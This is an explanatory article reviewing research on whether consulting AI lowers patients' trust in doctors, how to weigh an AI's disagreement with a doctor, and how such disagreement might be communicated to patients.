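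## Does consulting AI cost a doctor trust even without disagreement?

Consulting AI slightly lowers patients' trust in a doctor even without disagreement, at least when patients know almost nothing else about the doctor. The loss seems to shrink or disappear when patients can see that the doctor reached a conclusion before turning to the AI.

The Penn State experiment could have detected a loss of trust caused by consulting AI only if it included a group whose doctor consulted nobody. Even then, 135 people would be too few to reliably detect a loss of the size larger studies have found, about 0.3 standard deviations.

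### Advertisements that mention AI

In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults a made-up advertisement for a family doctor (*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Each person was randomly assigned one of four versions. One didn't mention AI, and in the other three the doctor used it for paperwork, diagnosis or treatment. The paperwork version included the line "We use innovative AI tools to make your appointment less bureaucratic" (AusDoc, *Patients dislike GPs advertising their AI use, JAMA research suggests*).

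| Average rating (1–5) | No mention of AI | AI for paperwork | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

All three AI versions scored significantly lower than the first version on every measure. Ratings of competence, trustworthiness and empathy were slightly lower, by 0.14 to 0.28 points (0.16 to 0.34 standard deviations). Willingness to make an appointment fell further, by up to 0.46 points. Doctors who used AI still scored above the middle of the scale on every measure.

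The three AI versions didn't differ significantly from one another, which is strange because software that fills in forms has no obvious bearing on whether a doctor is competent or kind. Participants may have reacted to the word "AI". They may also have reacted to the promotional wording, since the version without AI had no equivalent sentence. A doctor who promoted "innovative" scheduling software might have received slightly lower ratings too.

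A second experiment addresses that objection. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, published on 1 October 2026, Reis, Choi and colleagues showed 1,030 US adults three doctors' advertisements each. About half of the participants read that all three doctors used AI for diagnosis and treatment, and the rest read that none of them ever did. Everyone therefore read a statement about AI, and the doctors who used it still did worse on all ten measures. They seemed less warm and less competent, and participants were less willing to book with them or follow their treatment plans. Participants would also pay less, travel less far and wait less time to see them, and were more likely to want a second opinion from another doctor.

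The researchers call this an "AI-use penalty". Calculated from their published statistics, it was about 0.4 standard deviations for warmth and nearly 0.6 for willingness to make an appointment or follow the treatment plan. (Each participant rated three doctors, and averaging the ratings removes some noise, so the effects look slightly larger than they would for one advertisement.)

In this design, theistatement "We never use AI" probably appeals to people who dislike AI, so part of the gap may reflect extra trust in doctors who avoid it. If so, a doctor who uses AI loses less trust than these figures suggest, compared with one who doesn't mention the subject. But this effect can't explain the 2025 result, and an extra sentence can't explain the 2026 one, so the loss of trust looks real, even if its size is uncertain.

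Consulting AI also affects how people judge the advice itself. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two earlier studies in which 2,280 participants received the same medical information but were told it came from different sources. People rated advice from "human + AI" as less reliable and less empathetic than advice from a human physician, and were less willing to follow it. This seems to conflict with the Penn State finding that CareBot's agreement made a recommendation more credible, but that finding may come only from comparing agreement with disagreement. The label "human + AI" also doesn't specify whether the human or the AI came up with the advice, whereas the Penn State participants heard Dr. Alex's recommendation before CareBot commented on it.

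### Who minds most?

The 2026 penalty hardly depended on the doctor's age, gender or race. In an analysis the team had not planned, nearly all the effects were stronger among participants under 45. Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people may know AI better and so be more aware of its limits.

Other evidence doesn't fit this very well. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey conducted through social media, trust in AI among respondents who had used it for their health was highest at ages 25 to 34 (an average of 4.21 out of 5) and lowest at 65 and over (1.76). Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found that AI-assisted diagnosis reduced trust less among people who used AI more often. The loss appeared larger among people who claimed to know more about AI, but chance could explain that result.

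People can trust a chatbot and still think less of a doctor who uses one. Patients who already ask a chatbot about their symptoms may wonder what the doctor adds. None of these studies tested that explanation, and the age difference needs to be tested in a planned experiment before anyone relies on it.

People also talk about AI differently when they have their own doctor in mind. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most participants said their opinion of their provider wouldn't change if the provider used AI. Many saw using AI as a sign that a doctor was keeping up to date, and one said they would probably think more highly of a provider who used it. By contrast, *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one in four Americans is comfortable with their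 doctor using AI, though patients can be uncomfortable with a tool and still trust the doctor using it.

An advertisement gives people little other information, so a single sentence about AI can have an outsized influence. Reis and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in practice, where patients know more. The lung-scan experiment provides some support for this, since a radiologist whose AI agreed did just as well as one working alone. The profile study of 415 people is a partial exception to the advertising results because its statement about agreement with AI had no significant overall effect on the doctor's credibility.

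### When the doctor decides first

How the doctor uses AI seems to matter more than whether the doctor uses it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, by Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, describes two vignette experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 people. Participants imagined being the patient in four appointments with an unfamiliar eye doctor, including a diabetes screening and an emergency with a detached retina. The AI either only displayed information, such as highlighted features in a picture of the retina, or also suggested a diagnosis. In the second experiment, some doctors gave their own assessment before looking at the AI's output.

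| Trust in the medical decisions (1–7) | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| AI displayed information, doctor used it from the start | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, doctor used it from the start | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| AI displayed information, doctor assessed first | Not tested | 5.54 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, doctor assessed first | Not tested | 5.35 |

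An AI that suggested a diagnosis from the start lowered trust in the doctor by about 0.3 points in both experiments. Trust did not fall significantly if the doctor assessed the patient first. An AI that only displayed information did not lower trust either, and in the second experiment it significantly increased trust compared with no AI. Ratings of the doctor's own trustworthiness did not fall in these cases either.

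Participants' comments help explain why the order mattered. One person imagined a stressed doctor passing on the AI's recommendation just to get through the day's work. Participants also wanted the AI as an independent second opinion, but the two judgements aren't independent if the doctor sees the AI's answer before making a diagnosis. One person was comfortable with the AI "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand".

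Patients can only value the order if they notice it. The second experiment excluded 108 of its 850 respondents because they got the order wrong when asked about it afterwards. Including them didn't change the pattern, but more patients might miss the order in a real appointment, which is busier than a few paragraphs of text. The samples were also young, averaging about 25, and around 70% female. If people under 45 do penalise AI use more, it is a little surprising that this group accepted most forms of it.

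Willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than trust did. In the first experiment, it didn't differ significantly between the groups. Every appointment ended with a worrying result that needed treatment, so participants may have chosen to follow the advice to be safe, whatever they thought of the doctor's methods.

### What this suggests about the "lazy" Dr. Alex

The German vignettes tested the effect of consulting an AI without saying what the AI had concluded. Dr. Alex also reached a judgment before consulting CareBot, so the German results suggest that the consultation by itself should have done little harm. Yet CareBot's agreement apparently made the doctor seem lazier.

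The result may be due more to disagreement than to agreement. If the experiment had only two groups, finding that the doctor seemed lazier after the AI agreed is the same as finding that the doctor seemed more hardworking after it disagreed. A doctor who invites an objection and lets the patient hear it may seem to be making an extra effort. In that case, Dr. Alex might have seemed no lazier after CareBot agreed than a doctor who had never consulted it.

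Patients can also think a doctor is lazy and still trust them. Schaffernak and colleagues asked about trust and trustworthiness, not effort, so their participants might have thought the doctor was taking a shortcut without losing much trust in them.

If Penn State's press release is right that disagreement made Dr. Alex look lazy, the German experiments are less helpful, because their participants never learned whether the AI disagreed with the doctor.

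### Other clinicians are harsher

Deciding before consulting AI protects a doctor less well among colleagues than among patients. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital system, to judge a doctor who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The doctor always made the same recommendation, but used no AI, used generative AI as the main tool for making the decision, or used it only to verify a decision.

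On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of the doctor's clinical skill averaged 5.93 without AI, 3.79 with AI as the main tool and 4.99 with AI as a check. Ratings of overall competence were almost identical, at 5.99, 3.71 and 4.94. Using AI as a check avoided a little over half of the loss. The remaining drop in clinical skill was about 0.6 standard deviations, or twice the drop in trustworthiness in the 2025 advertisements.

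These clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7) and a version customised for their institution as more useful (4.96). Yang and colleagues suggest that observers give the AI some of the credit that would otherwise go to the doctor, so a clinician could approve of the tool and still think less of a colleague who needed it.

That explanation might apply to patients too, but clinicians have good reasons to be stricter. They know how hard it is to choose a diabetes drug and may expect any competent doctor to do it unaided, while a patient looking at a picture of a retina has no such standard. The tools also differed, since the German vignettes described systems built to analyse images.

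The survey took place in August and September 2024, when AI use was less common among US physicians, so clinicians may be more forgiving now. The respondents were volunteers from one hospital system, and 123 people started the questionnaire without finishing it. Still, colleagues' opinions can affect patients indirectly. People often find a specialist through another doctor, and a doctor who expects colleagues to disapprove may avoid AI or keep quiet about using it.

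### When the patient consults the AI

Patients may react differently when they consult the AI themselves. On 10 October 2026, Yesil (2026) reported a study that seems to show the opposite of an AI-use penalty, but the article's headline, *Patients using AI trust their doctors more*, goes well beyond the evidence. In the study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang interviewed 48 people in China and surveyed another 546. All of them had used AI for their health, so there were no non-users to compare them with.

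In the survey, patients who thought more highly of the AI also tended to trust doctors more (a correlation of 0.49). Trust was also higher among those who said the AI's assessments matched their doctors' (0.44) and those who said it helped them understand their doctors' reasoning (0.46). Yesil writes that these two experiences "directly increased" trust, but a survey taken at one time can't establish that. People who already trust their doctors may be quicker to notice when an AI agrees with those doctors.

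The survey's six main measures were all positively correlated with one another (0.44 to 0.63), so a habit of rating everything highly could explain part of the pattern. The AI consultation and the medical visit also didn't have to be about the same illness.

The interviews are more informative about disagreement. One participant with gum disease had asked an AI about a painful tooth late at night and learned that irrigation, or rinsing out the affected area, might help. The next day, the dentist recommended removing the tooth. Afraid of that, the participant asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. The AI and the dentist had initially suggested different treatments, but the patient raised the difference as a question and never had to decide which of them was right.

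Another participant did report trusting a physician less. An AI had suggested that the participant's pain could be shingles, but the physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second physician later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and no breast problem was found. This case differs from CareBot's unexplained objection because another doctor had supported the AI by the time the participant lost trust. It is also a single case, and most participants whose AI differed from their doctor in minor ways asked questions or saw another physician.

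Many of the people Ding and Wang interviewed hid their use of AI from their doctors. One feared the doctor would think "I didn't trust him" and treat them differently. Those who told their doctors generally described helpful responses, such as fuller explanations, but patients are probably more likely to tell a doctor who already seems approachable.

Experiments outside medicine give the fear some support. In *Offended by the algorithm*, Spassova and Palmeira (2026) studied how advisers react when a client also consults an AI. They ran four experiments with roughly 180 to 300 people each, according to Setionago (2026) in *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*. Advisers were less motivated to work with clients who had consulted an AI than with clients who had consulted another human adviser. They also thought these clients less competent and less warm.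 The reaction persisted when the client had used AI only for background information.

Monash University's *Revealed* describes a scenario in which participants imagined spending an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America. The client then booked through another travel agent, either human or AI, and came back months later for help with a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client who had booked with the AI. They had lost the sale in both cases, so the lost business doesn't explain the difference. The researchers' explanation is that advisers consider AI far inferior to themselves and feel insulted by the comparison.

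Only the first experiment used people with real experience of advising clients. The others asked members of the public to imagine being advisers in fields such as travel planning, finance and nutrition. None of the reported scenarios involved a doctor. Doctors usually have less to fear than these advisers from losing one client to a chatbot, and more reason to want to know what the client has read. Spassova recommends that clients not mention consulting AI for now. That may be sensible with a travel agent, but a patient who follows this advice could fail to tell a doctor about a remedy the patient has already tried.

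Doctors themselves sound more welcoming. *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, a survey by the appointment-booking company Zocdoc, found that 77% of providers felt positively about patients using AI for medical questions, and nearly four in five wanted patients to tell them about it. But welcoming AI in general is easier than welcoming being second-guessed, and physicians in the AMA survey were split on whether patients should use AI for second opinions.

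Observing doctors at work would provide better evidence than surveys or role-play. Burtch (2026), in *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, registered a field experiment in which patients share diagnostic suggestions with physicians during online consultations. Its main outcome is how closely the physicians' diagnoses and recommended actions match the correct ones. An offended doctor could still score well by making the right decision, so this measure may reflect the quality of care more than the doctor-patient relationship.

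## Should a patient trust the doctor less when AI disagrees?

A single disagreement is a good reason to be less sure of the doctor's recommendation, but usually a weak reason to think the doctor is less competent. Whether it is a reason to reject the advice depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A patient can change any one of these judgments without changing the others.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous. The doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 76%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the AI does no worse than usual on the cases the doctor gets wrong. (The 80% is invented, and the 76% comes from a test of chatbots described below.) Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

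| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 608 | 192 |
| Doctor wrong | 152 | 48 |

The doctor and the AI agree about 656 patients, with both right or both wrong. The doctor is right about 608 of those, or 93%. They disagree about the other 344, and the doctor is right about 192 of those, or 56%. A patient who was 80% sure of the doctor's answer should therefore gain 13 percentage points of confidence from agreement and lose 24 from disagreement, which has the larger effect because it is less common.

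The patient's belief in the doctor's general competence should change much less, because one case is a tiny sample of a doctor's work. Suppose the patient thinks this doctor is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a weaker one, who is right 70% of the time. The AI would disagree with the good doctor in 29% of cases and with the weaker one in 40%. Because those rates are close, one disagreement is only weak evidence of which kind of doctor this is. It lowers the chance that this is the good doctor from 50% to 42%, and the doctor's expected accuracy on the next case from 80% to 78.5%.

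Disagreement from the AI lowers the doctor's expected accuracy more when the patient knows little about the doctor. If the doctor could be one who is right either 99% or 61% of the time, expected accuracy would fall to about 75%. Participants in the Penn State experiment had only just met Dr. Alex, so some loss of trust was reasonable. We can't tell whether they overreacted without knowing how much their trust fell.

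Whether to follow the advice depends on how much harm it could do if it's wrong, as well as how likely it is to be right. Someone who is 56% sure that CBT will help can sensibly try it, because a few weeks of exercises are unlikely to do much harm. But someone who is only that sure a lump is harmless should have it tested.

### When both make the same mistake

In practice, a doctor's and an AI's errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for both. In the next table, the doctor is still right 80% of the time and the AI 76%, but they are wrong about the same patients more often.

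| Patients (of 1,000) for whom both are wrong | Doctor right when they agree | Doctor right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (independent errors) | 93% | 56% |
| 100 | 87% | 58% |
| 150 | 83% | 64% |

With 150 shared errors, agreement between the doctor and the AI is barely more reassuring than the doctor's opinion alone. The two disagree less often, and a disagreement is a little less worrying because the AI alone is wrong in a larger share of those cases.

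Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a 1986 software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 separately written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Amoei and colleagues add that a language model trained on doctors' writing may pick up the same rules of thumb that mislead doctors.

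Physicians are also more likely to miss a diagnosis when a language model misses it. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. They still caught many of the models' errors, but fewer than if the errors had been independent.

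Most diagnoses have more than two possible answers, so a doctor and an AI can both be wrong and still disagree. This makes agreement more reassuring, and Zöller and colleagues found that physicians and models were less likely to match when both were wrong. But it also means that neither may be right when they disagree. If the doctor and the AI in the worked example never made the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor would be right in 49% of disagreements, the AI in 39% and neither in 12%.

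Asking another chatbot to settle the disagreement helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree with each other when both are wrong, especially when the models are more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models on difficult science questions, also found that the two companies' models shared some confident errors.

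### Who should judge first?

An AI may also agree with a doctor because it has seen the doctor's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to work with doctors. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group worked alone first, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and could then revise those answers.

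In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The researchers found that the physician's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it was told to disregard them.

If the AI in the worked example copied the doctor in 40% of cases and judged independently in the rest, the doctor would be right 86% of the time when they agreed, down from 93%. When they disagreed, the doctor would still be right 56% of the time, because an AI that disagrees can't have copied the doctor. CareBot gave its opinion after Dr. Alex, so its agreement deserved less weight than its disagreement.

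The order made little difference to the physicians' overall scores. They averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. The trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of three points. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the parts that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps. But the AI alone averaged 87%, so relying on it usually helped.

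Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in which incorrect recommendations from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, which fits the German finding that patients have more trust in doctors who decide before consulting AI. The AI should also receive the case without the doctor's conclusion, which would make its agreement stronger evidence that the doctor is right.

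### Why a treatment for stress is different

The worked example assumes that one answer is right and the other wrong. That assumption fits a biopsy, where a laboratory can check the answer, much better than it fits Dr. Alex's recommendation. CBT, regular exercise and a change of job might all reduce someone's stress, so Dr. Alex could be right to recommend CBT and CareBot right to prefer something else. No one can check the answer afterwards, because a patient who feels better after six weeks of CBT might have recovered without it.

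The patient also knows things that neither the doctor nor the AI does, such as whether the short CBT session helped and whether they would do the exercises. So when the two disagree about therapy, the patient should ask about the alternatives, but the disagreement is weaker evidence of a mistake than a disagreement about a scan.

The researchers probably chose CareBot's verdict without regard to whether CBT suited the participant, but participants had no way to know that.

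### How good is AI medical advice?

When there are only two possible answers and the doctor's and AI's errors are independent, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right when they disagree. If the AI in the worked example were right 90% of the time instead of 76%, the doctor would be right in only 31% of disagreements. A patient's reaction should therefore depend heavily on how accurate the AI is.

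The 76% comes from *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a study that Sundar also worked on. In autumn 2024, 34 students and staff at Penn State asked chatbots about real or imagined health problems. Nine physicians rated the 212 answers, with one physician per answer. The team presented the study at a conference in June 2026.

| Model | Answers | Rated accurate |
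|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 26 | 84.6% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 40 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 140 | 73.6% |
| Llama3-8b | 6 | 50.0% |
| All | 212 | 76.2% |

About two-thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the average mostly reflects that model. An answer counted as accurate if its validity score was at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 means "average". Only 56% scored 4 or 5. On the other hand, the study was a competition with a $1,000 prize for the most harmful response, which may have encouraged participants to try to make the chatbots fail.

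Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes the AI error rate as roughly double that of human physicians. If doctors were right about 88% of the time, they would be right in 70% of their disagreements with such an AI on questions with two possible answers. However, the physicians in this study only graded answers, so the study didn't measure how well doctors would have answered the same questions.

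Newer models do better, and sometimes much better than doctors. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) gave 150 invented primary-care cases to four general-purpose models, a medical system called Doctorina and eight physicians in Poland. Each had to question a simulated patient before making a diagnosis.

| | First diagnosis correct | Score for initial treatment (0–100) |
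|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 70.7% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 61.2 |

If these figures held in ordinary practice, a disagreement would more often mean that the doctor was wrong. Most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, but that doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5 had the best treatment score. A bigger limitation is that the physicians couldn't see or examine patients. Physicians and AI systems shared errors here too. All five AI systems got eight of the cases wrong, and in seven of those, every physician who tried the case was also wrong. If physicians' errors were independent of the AI systems' errors, the physicians' 43% error rate would predict three or four such cases at most.

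OpenAI's benchmark of clinical work had a similar result. GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The test was deliberately hard. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians looking for the models' weaknesses. But the benchmark covers consultations, documentation and research for clinicians, and patients ask questions differently.

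Patients often leave out information when they consult an AI. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Zada and colleagues that gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete descriptions like those a patient might type. Expert and non-expert judges both accepted only 31% of its 94 answers. The review also cites a 2026 comparison of six chatbots on chronic cough. Their average accuracy was about 80%, but they overlooked significant clinical information in every case. An AI should do better when a doctor gives it the full record than when a patient describes the case from memory, so the same model can deserve different amounts of trust in the two situations.

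### Can patients tell good advice from bad?

Patients mostly can't judge each of an AI's answers on its merits, so they need to know how accurate the AI is in general. The MIT study of medical answers, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), consisted of three experiments with 100 people each. In the first, participants guessed correctly only about half the time whether an answer was written by a doctor or by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Four physicians had sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy beforehand.

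In the second experiment, participants judged answers without being told whether they came from a doctor or an AI. They considered 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy AI answers scored 4.06 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the doctors' answers 3.85, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers as the doctors'.

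Some of this reflects the comparison, because the doctors had written short replies on a public health forum, some of them full of typing errors, and an answer could count as "low-accuracy" if most of the physicians had rated it "maybe". Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but they also write better, so the remaining mistakes may be harder for a patient to spot.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested the effect of explanations directly. The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image-recognition model always classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only the model's classification and confidence, while others also read an explanation by GPT-4V,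 an older OpenAI model that can interpret images.

| Change in the public's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Verdict with GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Verdicts with explanations still helped overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for verdicts alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, explained verdicts would do more harm than good once its accuracy fell below about 61%. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu warns that fluent wording can make a wrong answer sound plausible.

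The study also included 153 primary care doctors, and wrong AI verdicts barely affected their accuracy. The researchers credit the doctors' expertise, and medical students were indeed easier to mislead. But the doctors had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph, and their first answer, without AI, was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. When doctors saw the AI's verdict and GPT-4V's explanation before answering, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. Doctors are probably better than patients at spotting bad AI advice, but the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that they are still quite susceptible to it.

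Given these results, it is risky for a patient to choose between the doctor and the AI based on which gives the better explanation. The risk is greater for patients with a strong machine heuristic, because it leads them to trust an AI without knowing how accurate it has been.

### Doubting a doctor who is right, or trusting one who is wrong

In the worked example, a patient who always sides with the doctor is wrong in 152 of the 344 disagreements, while one who always sides with the AI is wrong in 192. Neither rule is safe, and patients can't tell from their general attitude to AI whether the doctor or the AI is right in a particular case.

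People who have already formed an opinion seem to ignore AI advice too often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical. People and AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in roughly 62% of those. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right. They kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, largely because they resisted most of its advice, good or bad.

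A patient, by contrast, has two outside opinions and often no firm view of their own. Loyalty to a familiar doctor could have the same effect as confidence in one's own judgement, and lead the patient to dismiss a correct warning from the AI. A patient who has just met the doctor feels less of that loyalty and may give up the doctor's good recommendation too easily.

When a disagreement matters, getting more evidence is a better response. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending such cases to an independent second clinician. In the worked example, a second doctor who is also right 80% of the time and settles every disagreement would raise overall accuracy from 80% to 88%, provided that the two doctors and the AI make independent errors.

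Berger and colleagues tested this method on their datasets by letting a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, break the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Shared errors limited the gain, because when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. The method also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which would be expensive if each one meant another medical appointment.

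That expense is easy to justify for a disagreement about chemotherapy. For everyday stress, trying CBT for a few weeks may be cheaper and more informative than another consultation. The second doctor would also never see the 48 patients in the worked example for whom the doctor and the AI were both wrong, because nobody would have a reason to check when the two agreed.

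## What should a doctor say when AI disagrees?

If an AI's disagreement could change what the patient decides, the doctor should probably say plainly that the AI disagrees, give its reason and explain what happens next. This advice is mostly a judgement, because no published trial seems to have compared ways of telling patients about a disagreement. Two of the Penn State researchers have given different advice on whether to mention the disagreement at all.

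### The researchers' advice

According to Penn State, Chen suggests that a doctor could say one of their tools "has highlighted a few points" that deserve a closer look, and then offer to explore them with the patient. The patient learns that there is something to discuss, but not that an AI system has rejected the doctor's recommendation.

Sundar recommends "calling extra attention" to the disagreement and showing that the doctor is dealing with it, which he thinks makes the doctor seem less lazy. The doctor can then explain why the AI might have reached a different conclusion. In Sundar's example, the AI's data come from a mostly white, Western sample, so its results might not apply to a non-Western patient.

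Chen and Sundar both want the doctor to look into the AI's objection with the patient. But Chen's wording is meant to avoid raising a doubt, while Sundar would raise the doubt and then try to resolve it. Chen's indirect wording also works only if the patient doesn't already know what the AI concluded. Dr. Alex had offered CareBot's opinion on the recommendation, so a vague remark about "tools" would have sounded evasive.

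The researchers don't appear to have tested either suggestion. Their experiment varied CareBot's verdict, and the public accounts don't mention Dr. Alex giving different explanations. Chen and colleagues call their advice "practical suggestions", which seems right. Sundar's advice also assumes that disagreement makes the doctor look lazy, but according to both of the team's abstracts, agreement creates that impression. The journal article also has suggestions for communicating agreement, but Penn State's release doesn't include them. An obvious one would be for the doctor to mention what they had checked themselves.

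Sundar's example about the data helps only if it is true. Doctors often can't find out, so a doctor who blames the data may be guessing. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* notes that developers are "generally not willing" to provide documentation about their training data. From 1 January 2027, California will require developers of AI systems that support clinical decisions to give clinics a summary of the training data, including how well the data represent different groups, where that is known.

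Unrepresentative data would also make the AI's agreement less reliable, so a doctor who brings up the problem only when the AI disagrees is making an excuse. Even a real flaw in the AI doesn't show that CBT suits the patient.

### What patients want to know

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults think it is extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care. Only 7% think it matters little or not at all. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Most want their provider to tell them when AI helps make a diagnosis (81%) or even schedule an appointment (56%). Most (63%) also want more say over whether providers use AI, while 21% are comfortable with the say they have.

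In Pew Research Center's breakdown by race, 86% of White adults and 64% of Black adults wanted to know about AI in diagnosis. Only 18% of Black adults answered "no," and 15% weren't sure.

Pew asked about the use of AI, but not about cases where it disagrees with the doctor. A doctor could satisfy most of these people by mentioning AI at the first appointment and never reporting what it concluded. But people who want to know that an AI took part in a diagnosis would probably also want to know if it reached a different one from the doctor's.

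Survey respondents can also ask for openness without having to experience its effects. In the experiments with advertisements, people thought less of doctors who mentioned AI, so a doctor who is as open as patients say they want may lose some of their trust. Patients can consistently want openness even if it lowers their trust, since people often want information because it might change their minds.

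Some patients would rather not hear about the AI. One man interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools he wouldn't ask about. Another patient wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Physicians in the study were also divided.

In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, physicians considered openness a key part of the relationship with a patient in mental health care. One family doctor advised telling patients that "you're using this tool to confirm what your suspicions are", which is harder to say when the tool doesn't confirm them.

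### When tact becomes concealment

The best argument for Chen's wording is that it can give the patient everything useful in the AI's objection. Suppose the AI doubts that CBT will help because the patient's tiredness could come from a sleep disorder. A doctor who says "let's talk more about your sleep" has acted on the objection, and the patient loses little by not knowing where the idea came from. Doctors consult many sources without mentioning each one. An AI developer in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* made this comparison, saying that patients don't necessarily need to know when a doctor has looked something up in a book or online.

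Tact may also prevent needless alarm. In the Milan experiment on mammograms, far more women felt anxious when the AI's result conflicted with the radiologist's. Doctors already show one another similar tact, as when the Dutch specialists left minor discrepancies out of their second opinions.

However, the disagreement is evidence about whether the doctor is right. In the worked example, it lowered the chance that the doctor was right from 80% to 56%. A patient who hears only about "a few points" will probably still think the chance is 80%, and may turn down a second opinion they would have wanted if they had known it was 56%.

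Vagueness can also reduce trust. *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026), epocrates' summary of workshops with 34 Australian adults, reports that average trust in a long-term care scenario fell from 5.1 to 4.4 out of 7 when it was less clear how the care would use AI and participants' data. It was also less clear which organisations were involved, which may explain part of the drop. In short-term care, perceived benefit rose from 5.2 to 6.0 despite similar uncertainty, because participants cared most about speed when someone was acutely ill. A course of therapy is more like long-term care.

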